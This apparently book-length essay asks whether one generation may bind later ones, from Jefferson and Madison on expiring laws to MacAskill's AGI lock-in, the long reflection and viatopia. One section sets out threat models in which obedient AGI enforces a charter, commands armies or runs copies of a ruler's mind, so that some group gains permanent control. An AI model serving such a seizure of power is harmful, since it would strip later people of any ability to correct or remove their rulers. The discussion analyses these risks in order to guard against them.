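Entrenchment is a matter of degree. In the United States, three-quarters of the states must ratify a constitutional amendment, so any thirteen can block one, and the thirteen least populous have less than 5% of the country's people. The table also isn't a strict ranking, because a constitution that half the country is campaigning to change may bind people less tightly than an upbringing that leaves them unable to imagine an alternative.

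### Whether the dead may govern the living

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic argument against binding later generations in a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789. The letter ended two years of correspondence about the proposed Bill of Rights, according to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*. Jefferson starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. The historian Herbert Sloan notes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that Jefferson's principle was commonplace at the time. More unusually, Jefferson used it to work out a date on which every law should expire.

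When a landowner dies, Jefferson argues, his land returns to society, and a son or creditor who receives it does so only because the law allows it. The landowner had no natural right to leave debts on the land. If he had, he could have spent several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole nation, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

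To find out how long a nation may bind itself, Jefferson imagines a generation who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they may take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. In a real country people come of age and die every day, so he uses a French mortality table to calculate how long it takes for half the adults alive at a given time to die. He gets 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. He holds that public debts, laws and constitutions all lapse after that, and that enforcing them any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

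Jefferson expected the objection that later people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them, all of which make a law harder to repeal.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison divides public acts into constitutions, irrevocable laws such as those that create public debts, and ordinary laws. He argues that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and might leave the country without a government for a time. Debts can bind later generations because the dead leave improvements as well as bills, and people who enjoy the improvements should meet the terms attached to them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example,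 benefits people not yet born. Madison's rule is that the living shouldn't owe more than they have received. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those laws lapsed, people would fight violently over who owned what, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewdest and most enterprising.

Madison concludes that people give tacit assent to laws they don't oppose. He argues that even majority rule depends on this assent, since a minority has no natural duty to obey. Without it, each person who turned 21 would have to agree separately to be bound by the majority.

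Tacit consent is the weakest part of Madison's reply to Jefferson. Silence is evidence of consent only if people can object safely and have some chance of success, and enslaved people in Madison's Virginia had neither. But Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after 19 years doesn't solve the problem of consent. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes has had no say in it, and has to wait until 40 for it to expire. Madison seems right that the living can owe something for what they inherit, and Jefferson seems right that a power of repeal may be worth very little. Madison wrote that he would be very pleased to see the country keep Jefferson's principle in view as "a salutary curb on the living generation", though he had little hope of it.

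Later in 1790, after the revolutionary assembly had confiscated the church's property, Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* took a position much further from Jefferson's. Burke accepts that society is a contract, but he distinguishes it from a partnership in pepper and coffee, which the partners may dissolve at will. He calls society a partnership in science, art and virtue. Its aims take many generations to achieve, so its members include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He argues that the living may tear it apart only out of necessity, not in the hope of some improvement.

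Burke gives a good reason for not wrecking in a year what took centuries to build. The same reason supports leaving later people free to change things, because the unborn are partners too and may inherit something they have reason to reject. Slavery in the West Indies, for example, was already an old institution in 1790. An arrangement's age may be evidence that it works for somebody, but we still need to ask who benefits from it.

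In an 1869 essay reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, John Stuart Mill seeks a compromise over endowments. He accepts that a fund can become worse than useless if someone who died five hundred years ago fixed its purpose forever. But he wants the state to respect the donor's purpose for fifty or a hundred years, roughly as long as anyone can foresee. After that, the state may redirect the money, provided it goes to another lasting purpose and not to current expenses.

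Mill's other reason for the delay is that majorities don't pay for ideas they find odd. One donor had left money for a hospital for sick animals, and the newspapers mocked him. Mill thought such a hospital would be very useful and believed nobody in Europe had ever founded one. Fifty or a hundred years of protection would often give a good but unpopular idea time to become ordinary.

*Perpetual Foundations* objects to Mill's earlier, 1833 version of the argument, which stressed the difference between the living and the dead. When the state redirects an old fund, the living clergy or charities that depend on it lose, and living politicians gain power. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that only the dead lose control. It also shows why the terms of Mill's 1869 proposal matter. The government has less opportunity to punish its opponents if everyone knows the date in advance and it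 can't spend the money on its own bills.

The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis worried about a much stronger kind of binding. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others and, in the long run, of earlier generations over later ones. Normally each generation limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against them. Lewis imagines an age that throws off its own traditions and also learns to shape its descendants' minds through selective breeding and scientific psychology. That age would rule all later ones, leaving the last human beings with the least power of all, and within it a few hundred planners would rule everybody else.

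Lewis didn't object to teaching values. Traditional teachers passed on a morality that bound them too, and he thought people could improve it from within, though they couldn't invent a new one. The planners he describes decide what conscience other people will have, and answer to no moral standard themselves. He concludes that they would have only their own impulses to guide them. This seems hasty, because a planner might sincerely believe in a creed and still do enormous damage with it. But the adviser can use the contrast to check whether Programme C's charter binds the people who write it as well as their successors. A charter that banned eating meat only from 2100 onwards would fail this check.

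### Rules that keep later choices open

Some rules restrict later people on one point but leave them freer overall. A rule against cancelling elections, for example, stops one majority from taking away the choices of every later one. The political theorist Stephen Holmes argues in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that constitutional rules can work like the rules of grammar, which limit how we speak but also let us say more. Germany's 1949 constitution bars any amendment that would undermine human dignity or democratic government. Its drafters remembered that the Nazis had used a two-thirds vote in parliament to end democracy.

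Protecting speech and votes also answers part of Jefferson's complaint that repeal is a poor safeguard when representation is unequal and factions control the government. Repeal works better if critics can speak openly and voters can remove officials who ignore them. Later generations can then correct the other rules they inherit and argue about the rules for speech and voting as well.

However, any set of voting rules favours somebody. The US constitution gives every state two senators, so a resident of Wyoming has nearly seventy times as much representation in the Senate as a resident of California. No state can lose its equal share without its consent. The early constitution also let states exclude women and enslaved people from voting. So the argument supports entrenching people's ability to speak, organise and remove their rulers, but it doesn't show that present arrangements for doing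 so deserve the same protection.

### How binding could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists past sources of instability, such as foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change. Until now, every attempt to control the future has had to contend with these. Many people conclude that the effects of our actions eventually fade, and that extinction is the one clear exception.

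MacAskill disagrees in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. History might also settle if the things that have kept it moving stop. An action escapes washing out only if its effect could easily have been different, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is.

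Much of his argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He thinks it would speed up technology enough to make several kinds of lasting control possible:

- *Institutions that AI enforces.* A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way.
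- *Very long lives.* Death has removed every tyrant so far. But a Stalin who could upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, might rule indefinitely and fill the army and police with copies of himself.
- *Designed beings.* Rulers who could choose what AI systems and children will want could produce subjects who love the regime, and would have no need to spy on them. Even in a free society, parents might give all children the moral views of the day, which would remove one way that moral views have improved.
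- *Self-modification.* A religious zealot might make himself unable to doubt. Social pressure might lead other people to do the same with whatever opinions were respectable.
- *Concentrated power.* A world government would have no rivals to force it to change. A dictator would never need to hear an opposing view, and MacAskill thinks the people likely to reach that position are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.
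- *Space settlement.* If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them for ever. The strongest groups at the time would benefit if settlers could simply claim them, and the richest would benefit if governments auctioned them.

He adds that once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer upset the existing order.

A government could gain lasting control in stages. Suppose a world government can secure its power for 10 years, then uses that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has about a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting 10 million. If it instead has a 90% chance of surviving each *decade*, its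 chance of lasting even a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Lasting control therefore depends on whether rulers can roughly halve their yearly risk of losing power each time the period doubles.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and a one-third fall would reduce the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18%. By his estimate, then, most of the uncertainty about the future's value would remain in 2100.

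One objection is that his argument requires much more than the arrival of AGI. In August 2025 he cited a forecast from the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of existing by 2045. This doesn't show that anyone will be able to make an AGI enforce a constitution faithfully for a million years. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, whose author had argued that this century could be decisive, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

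The constitution would also be hard to interpret. An exact copy of the original AGI would preserve whatever it learned, but it would have to apply the constitution to cases the drafters never imagined. Suppose the constitution protects every "person", and engineers then build a mind that can split into a thousand and merge again. The AGI would decide how the protection applies, and might always decide the same way, but nobody at the start could have known what it would decide. The regime might therefore be very stable and still not produce the future its founders wanted.

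MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the long-run future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. Those values have lasted 250 years, but people have revised them heavily. The founders' constitution protected slavery, and undoing that took a civil war and several amendments. Their example is better evidence that values can last when people can correct them than that anyone should try to preserve them unchanged.

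None of these objections shows that lock-in is impossible. If there is even a modest chance of it, the adviser should ask who could enforce Programme C's charter. People may never be able to defy a charter enforced by an obedient AI army, whereas they can eventually defy one enforced by a court.

### How confident the binder needs to be

Suppose the adviser is considering whether to bind later people to a value. If the value is right, binding improves the future by some gain. If it is wrong, binding makes the future worse by some loss. Both compare binding with leaving the matter open. If *p* is the probability that the value is right, the expected benefit is

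p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

which is above zero only if

p > loss/(gain + loss)

For Programme C, suppose the quality of the future rises by 2 points if the value is right and falls by 4 if it is wrong. The threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or 67%. If she is 60% confident, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 points, so she should reject the charter even though she thinks its value is probably right.

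It is reasonable to count the loss from binding people to a wrong value as larger than the gain from binding them to a right one. Later people might well have kept a right value without a charter, so the charter adds only a little, whereas a charter for a wrong value prevents a correction they might otherwise have made. The scores used earlier give the same threshold, with the charter coming out ahead only if the chance of improvement was below one-third.

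It is easy to justify binding future people to some values. Someone who is 99% sure that slavery is wrong should be willing to entrench a ban on it, as the United States did with the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865. But four years earlier, Congress had passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery. Since an amendment can entrench a bad value as well as a good one, the decision to entrench a value should depend on how people became confident in it.

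Plenty of slaveholders felt certain too, so the adviser needs more than a feeling of certainty. She should ask how well the value has held up in open argument, whether the people it would burden had a say, and how often beliefs held with equal certainty have turned out to be wrong. She also has to choose a standard for judging whether a value is right. If half of her 99% confidence comes only from everyone she knows agreeing, she should lower it a good deal before using the formula.

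Making the charter last longer doesn't change the confidence she needs if it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. If both become a thousand times larger, she still needs 67%, but at 60% confidence the expected harm rises from 0.4 points to 400.

### Making mistakes cheaper

She could reduce the harm a mistake would do instead of becoming more confident. Suppose the charter allows amendments, and later people repeal half of the bad values in such charters and a quarter of the good ones. The loss falls from 4 to 2 and the gain from 2 to 1.5. Or suppose the charter has a *sunset clause*, so that it lapses on a set date unless people renew it. A mistake probably does more harm as time passes and circumstances change, so an early expiry might remove half the gain but three-quarters of the loss.

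| Design of the charter | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed | Expected benefit at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unamendable | 2 | 4 | 67% | −0.4 |
| Amendable, with half of good and bad values repealed | 1 | 2 | 67% | −0.2 |
| Amendable, with bad values repealed twice as often as good ones | 1.5 | 2 | 57% | +0.1 |
| Sunset clause | 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.2 |

The second row shows that an amendment rule doesn't lower the threshold if later people can't tell good values from bad. It helps only if they judge better than chance, which free speech and honest elections make more likely. Requiring a two-thirds vote twice, with an election in between, would also help keep a brief panic from removing a good value while still letting a lasting majority remove a bad one.

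If nobody acts, a charter with an amendment rule continues, while one with a sunset clause ends. Jefferson preferred expiry because inertia and vested interests protect bad laws. Madison pointed out that the same obstacles can also block renewal. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that people could manage without for a year or two, such as a subsidy or an emergency power. They are dangerous for the right to vote, because a government that expected to lose the next election could let that right lapse.

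The US constitution contains an early example of a temporary commitment. It stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment that would change this sooner. That was a terrible thing to entrench for twenty years, but it had an end date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The rule giving states equal votes in the Senate has no end date and is still in force.

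Donors can limit themselves in the same way. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* reports that Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune building the retailer Sears, Roebuck, designed his foundation to close after his death. In it, Heather Higgins argues that a fixed lifespan is the only effective way to keep a foundation from straying far from its founder's intentions. So a time limit can appeal to donors who distrust later generations as well as those who distrust themselves.

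### If nobody binds anything

The threshold test compares binding future people with leaving the matter open, but it may not stay open. If careful people refuse to bind anyone, the future may be decided by people without such scruples, or by the kind of undirected cultural drift that Hanson fears. Madison made a smaller version of this point when he said that unsettled laws favour the more enterprising. If, with nothing to prevent it, there is a 5% chance in each generation that some group will permanently impose bad values, the chance over ten generations is about 40%.

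This makes a strong case for rules that stop anyone from taking permanent control. Suppose such a rule would lose 1 point through reduced flexibility if nobody tried to take control, and gain 20 points if somebody did. By the same formula, the rule is worth having if the chance of an attempt is above 1/(20 + 1), or about 5%. If the rule would stop only one attempt in ten, the expected gain falls to 2 points and the threshold rises to 33%, which is still below 40%.

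But everyone can use this argument. As MacAskill notes, refusing to lock in your values can seem reckless if a fascist regime might take over later, and a fascist might say the same about liberal democracy. A government that seizes complete control to stop its rivals from doing so creates the kind of rule it said it feared. His account of escape velocity suggests that even ten years of emergency powers could make that control last. Protective rules must therefore restrain the people who enforce them. Surveillance powers should expire unless an elected legislature renews them, the courts and the army should answer to different people, and nobody should be able to suspend elections.

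The adviser could redesign Programme C along these lines. She could support constitutional protection for speech, elections and limits on power, with an amendment rule that is slow but usable. For the value she had wanted in the charter, she could instead set up a fifty-year endowment to pay for schools and advocates, who would have to persuade people to adopt it. If they succeeded, charter protection would be unnecessary, and if they failed, people in the 2070s could put the money to some other lasting use.

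## Deciding when to leave a question open for later generations

The adviser's redesigned charter protects speech and elections but leaves most questions about what is worth pursuing to people not yet born. A charter can leave too much open. People go without the benefits of a good answer until they choose one, and those who eventually choose may do no better than the adviser would have.

### What waiting is worth

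Economists worked out the value of waiting by thinking about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, looked at irreversible developments with uncertain future benefits. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model, in which a planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide later, when she will know how much people would gain from each use.

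Suppose a planner is deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. It will be worth 60 to later people if she develops it. If she leaves it wild, it will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. If she relies on averages, she compares 60 with 50 and develops it. But if she waits until she knows what the wild land is worth, she can keep it wild if the value is 100 and develop it for 60 if the value is 0. Waiting therefore yields 80 on average, which is 20 more than developing now. She should develop now only if that would bring in more than 20 in extra value before the later decision. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, including himself, simply used averages.

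The extra 20 is the *option value* of leaving the land alone:

option value = average value of the best choice once she knows − value of the choice that looks best now

The value of what a planner might learn by waiting can be zero but not negative, because if she learns nothing useful, she can still do what she would have done anyway. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that the argument for waiting requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and an irreversible step.

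The adviser can apply the same reasoning to values. Suppose humanity has to choose between two irreversible paths. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the first path is right. Committing to the first path now has an expected value of 0.6. If later people will choose correctly 80% of the time, waiting for them has an expected value of 0.8, minus whatever the delay loses. Waiting is better if the delay loses less than 25% of that 0.8, since a 25% loss would reduce it to 0.6.

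| Chance that later people choose correctly | Value of waiting, before any loss | Largest loss that still leaves waiting as good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | None: waiting is already worse |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 33% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 40% |

If later people will be right only 60% of the time, waiting gains nothing. The top row shows the danger of leaving a decision to a later generation. That generation may have worse judgement, and the earlier one can't overrule it. Arrow and Fisher's planner doesn't face this danger, because she makes both decisions and can ignore bad advice.

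The case for delay depends on later people judging better than we do. Suppose an adviser thinks a decision made now has a 60% chance of being right. The adviser thinks later people will be right 80% of the time if free debate survives, but only 40% of the time if propaganda replaces it. Even if delay does no harm, waiting is better than committing now only if free debate has a better than even chance of surviving.

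On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long period of reflection might be dangerous, because if moral progress has been a random walk and we have been lucky, another thousand years might undo the gains. However, a random walk doesn't tend to return to where it started, so later values would on average be no worse than ours, though waiting wouldn't improve them either. If each age's values were instead drawn at random, regardless of the previous age's, a lucky age would tend to be followed by worse ones. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. But some of those forces make beliefs worse.

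*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are too flawed to handle extremely powerful technologies, partly because we are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad we are. On this view, humanity needs a long time to correct its flaws, and may not succeed.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity wait before choosing its long-run future. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spends a period he calls the *long reflection* working out what kind of future would be best, and only then sets about achieving it.

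*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several of MacAskill's early descriptions of the idea. In one, perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling other stars or committing civilisation to any particular form. If humanity could last a billion years, that would be like spending seven hours of an 80-year life deciding what to do with the rest of it. MacAskill has also suggested a million years, while Ord writes of centuries or more.

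MacAskill wants people to commit in advance only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, more empathy and a better understanding of the facts. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI system to find out what is right and then do it. Instead, AI systems could suggest arguments while people made the judgements, or people could hand the judgements over to the systems very gradually.

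Reflecting for 10,000 years makes sense only if humanity is extremely safe in the meantime. Suppose that spreading to other stars would remove the risk of extinction, and that the adviser would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction from waiting. The risk on Earth would then have to be below about 0.29% per century. At 1% per century, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out before it finished reflecting.

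### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, which he calls *viatopia*. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) defines it as a stage at which society isn't yet ideal but is heading for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody knows what that future will look like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers might climb for a view of the country, even if they don't yet know where they should go.

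The long reflection is one possible viatopia. It might not take long, though, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. MacAskill (2026) therefore leaves its length open in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the footnoted version of the same essay. He also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. By "best feasible" he means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

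Suppose the best feasible future is one run on much better values, which the adviser scored at 100. A charter that fixed today's values would guarantee only 40, short of the expected score of 50 needed for a viatopia. If she leaves the question open, and values will become either much better or much worse, with much worse values scoring 10, society qualifies if the chance of improvement is at least about 44%. If there is also a 20% chance of extinction, which scores 0, the chance of improvement given survival has to be at least about 58%.

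The philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technology;
- the ability to cooperate well enough to avoid war and other destructive competition;
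- the ability to benefit from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should tend to win its debates, and its decisions should help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

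MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. *Utopianism* means describing an ideal society and trying to build it, but many of the utopias designed since Plato look dreadful to later readers. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended *piecemeal engineering*, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time without a grand plan. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach *protopianism*. MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

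One reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The question is fair because MacAskill's definition relies on a society's expected value, which nobody can estimate without some idea of where the society is going. The list is easier to use than the definition, since people can see whether a society avoids wars without knowing what an ideal society would be like. But abundance and technology also help tyrants, so they matter less than the conditions for steering. Mathers also noticed that neither list mentions concentrated power.

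Another reader, Simon, asked when viatopian and piecemeal reformers would disagree, since both want health and prosperity. They probably disagree less than MacAskill suggests, because a piecemeal reformer can count the loss of future choices as an urgent problem. Simon also thought that competitive markets with the right taxes might be enough to steer society. Ord replied that a market can be efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and still leave one person with everything and 8 billion in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would be necessary.

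### Whether people who reflect would agree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether later people would find the best futures if they had the chance. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. To reach one by agreement, most people with power would have to form an accurate view of what is good and be strongly motivated to bring about whatever is best, even if that isn't the cause they had always supported.

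People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find this very reassuring, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building a hospital. But their aims could move much further apart with far more advanced technology. The first might want to create beings in constant bliss who had hardly any desires, and the second would see little point in them.

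Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide either. Modern values look like an improvement to people who grew up with them, and they may have spread because they suited industrial economies. If machines do all the work, that advantage could disappear. Many groups also won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. People slaughter about 200 million chickens every day, and chickens can't protest or strike, nor could digital minds designed never to complain.

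Whether reflection would bring agreement depends partly on what morality is. According to *moral realism*, moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, careful people from different backgrounds might discover the same answers, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect those answers to strike most people as strange. Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is right necessarily gives a person some motive to do it. If it does, people may avoid arguments that would commit them to sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the arguments and act as before, as many people do when they conclude they should give more to charity.

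*Moral anti-realism* denies that moral questions have answers independent of people's attitudes. An anti-realist can still say that the best future is the one she would prefer after ideal reflection, but then other people have little reason to reach the same preference. Suppose two people become convinced that only happiness matters. They still have to decide which experiences count as the happiest, including experiences nobody has had yet, and what kinds of mind should have them. They also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much to trust their first intuitions and how much to value a simple theory. A small difference in any of these choices could lead them to want very different futures.

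Better advice might not help much, because people may not want to follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer might predict that, after countless years of reflection, they would decide their partner deserves no special treatment, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. Similarly, politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook.

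Billionaires' giving offers little support for the hope that everyone will become more generous once they have more than they can use. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, since a person might always want one more galaxy than a rival has.

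If agreement is unlikely, someone might seek as much power as possible so that their own values win. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond with rough numbers. A person who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. But suppose people would converge after reflection, and humanity could expect to achieve 10% of the possible value if it survived. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then do as much good. They think most people should act mainly on the assumption that convergence is possible, because people can achieve more if it is.

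This is a good answer for an ordinary person, but a much weaker one for a president or the head of a leading AI company, who might hope to control half the world rather than a ten-millionth of it. The main reason to stop them is that their values may be wrong and nobody could correct them.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to bargain. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can agree to start recycling if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Ord calls this *moral trade*. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is a more realistic route to a very good future than general agreement.

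Suppose two groups share 100 star systems. The larger group has 90 and needs only 10 of them to build everything it considers worthwhile. The smaller group has 10 and thinks every extra system is equally valuable. Without trade, the larger group achieves everything it wants and the smaller group achieves 10% of what it wants. If the larger group trades its 80 spare systems for something else it likes, the smaller group achieves 90% without making the larger group worse off.

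But if the larger group also wants as many systems as possible, each system one group gains is one the other loses. Both groups can benefit only by finding something they both value, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. Groups with similar values aren't always the easiest to bring together. Two religions that each want the whole galaxy to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

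Trade can also fail because of how people make decisions. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the best values. A majority could ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. The possibility of moral trade therefore gives the adviser a reason to prevent concentrated power, even if she doubts that reflection would ever bring agreement.

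Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to torture a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose people devote 95% of their resources to good things and 5% to carrying out threats. If one unit of bad cancels one unit of good, the net value is 90. If it cancels ten units, the net value is 45, and if it cancels twenty, the net value is −5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a good deal of effort, though they aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that prevented them. They say that little public research exists, partly because people worry that discussing threats makes them more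 likely.

### Who takes part, and who enforces the pause

A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that essays on this subject use the word "we" too freely. The reader thought that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) separates the difficulty of getting people to agree to reflect before they make large changes that are hard to reverse from the difficulty of getting them to act on their conclusions. Arel is optimistic, arguing that most people are satisfied once they have enough and that advanced AI could give them more than enough.

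Satisfied people might be willing to wait, but that wouldn't make them good at reflecting. Wei Dai, another of MacAskill's readers, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so telling them to let the better arguments win doesn't settle much. He thinks we may first need a convincing account of how to do philosophy properly. The adviser can at least support rules that don't depend on such an account. For example, no group should be able to silence its critics, and the people a decision would harm should be heard.

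Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity would have to make many of the most important choices before the long reflection could start. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the sort of question people were supposed to reflect on. So is whether to make people more intelligent so that they can reflect better, or make them live much longer so that they have a personal interest in seeing the reflection through. The participants might also defend whatever had made their own society possible, as Aristotle defended slavery.

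Stocker also doubts that the pause would last. The first group to settle other stars could gain so much that it would be tempted to leave early, and everybody else would know this. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people back. Some agreements survive such temptations because countries can watch one another and punish cheating. But even if the chance that somebody broke away were only 1% in each decade, the pause would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

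Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, thinks the difficulty goes well beyond a few dramatic decisions such as settling space. Many small choices, each reversible, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided to reorganise cities around the car, for example, but few cities could now easily do without it. To prevent all such change for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would require. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

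Hanson's objection seems decisive against stopping nearly all irreversible change for thousands of years, because a world stable enough to do that would already be close to the lock-in the pause was meant to prevent. The objection is much weaker against delaying a single step, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that safety and keeping options open often conflict, so it may not make sense to treat them as successive stages.

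A much shorter reflection would avoid some of these problems. If superintelligence could do the thinking in days, people would have less time to break away. Stocker replies that people would still have to build the system first, and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so. They would also have to decide whose way of reasoning it should follow.

### What people lose while they wait

Bostrom calculated that a small gain in safety matters more than even millions of years of delay in settling the galaxies. His calculation doesn't apply to benefits that disappear if people wait. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) gives the example of insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes.

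Suppose two countries are equally likely to end up controlling all the resources of space, and each thinks that half of them would be 80% as good as the whole. If they agree now to share, each gets 80% of the value for certain instead of a 50% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. So some agreements between rivals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. These agreements also bind later generations, so the limits on Programme C's charter should apply to them too.

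Leaving a question open can also prolong suffering that is already happening. More than 70 billion land animals a year die in factory farms, and waiting until philosophers agree about animal minds would keep those farms open in the meantime. If people closed the farms and later learned that chickens feel nothing, they could reopen them, but nobody can undo the harm to the chickens. In this case, concern for keeping options open supports acting now.

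### Judging a proposal to wait

Before she supports a delay, the adviser should ask four questions:

- *Is the step irreversible?* Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. It depends on whether the effects would fade by themselves and how hard it would be to reverse them deliberately.
- *Will judgement improve?* She should be able to say what later people will know, or be able to discuss, that people now can't. A delay can also pay if the step itself will do more good later.
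- *What do people lose meanwhile?* This includes opportunities that won't return, as well as benefits that arrive late.
- *Who can end the wait?* A delay that one group can extend forever is really a decision.

The ban on mining in Antarctica is a fairly good example of leaving a question open for later generations. Mining could do damage that lasts for centuries, scientists are still learning about the continent, and the minerals will still be there later. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review it.

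Suppose a proposed agreement would bar countries from claiming other star systems before 2126. The case for waiting is that claims might be impossible to reverse if star systems are easy to defend, and a century is a tiny part of the time available. The agreement should expire on a set date unless a broad majority of countries renews it, and no single country should control the force that upholds it. The hardest question is whether people in 2126 will judge better than people now. If both would be right only 60% of the time, waiting would not improve the decision, even if the delay did little harm.

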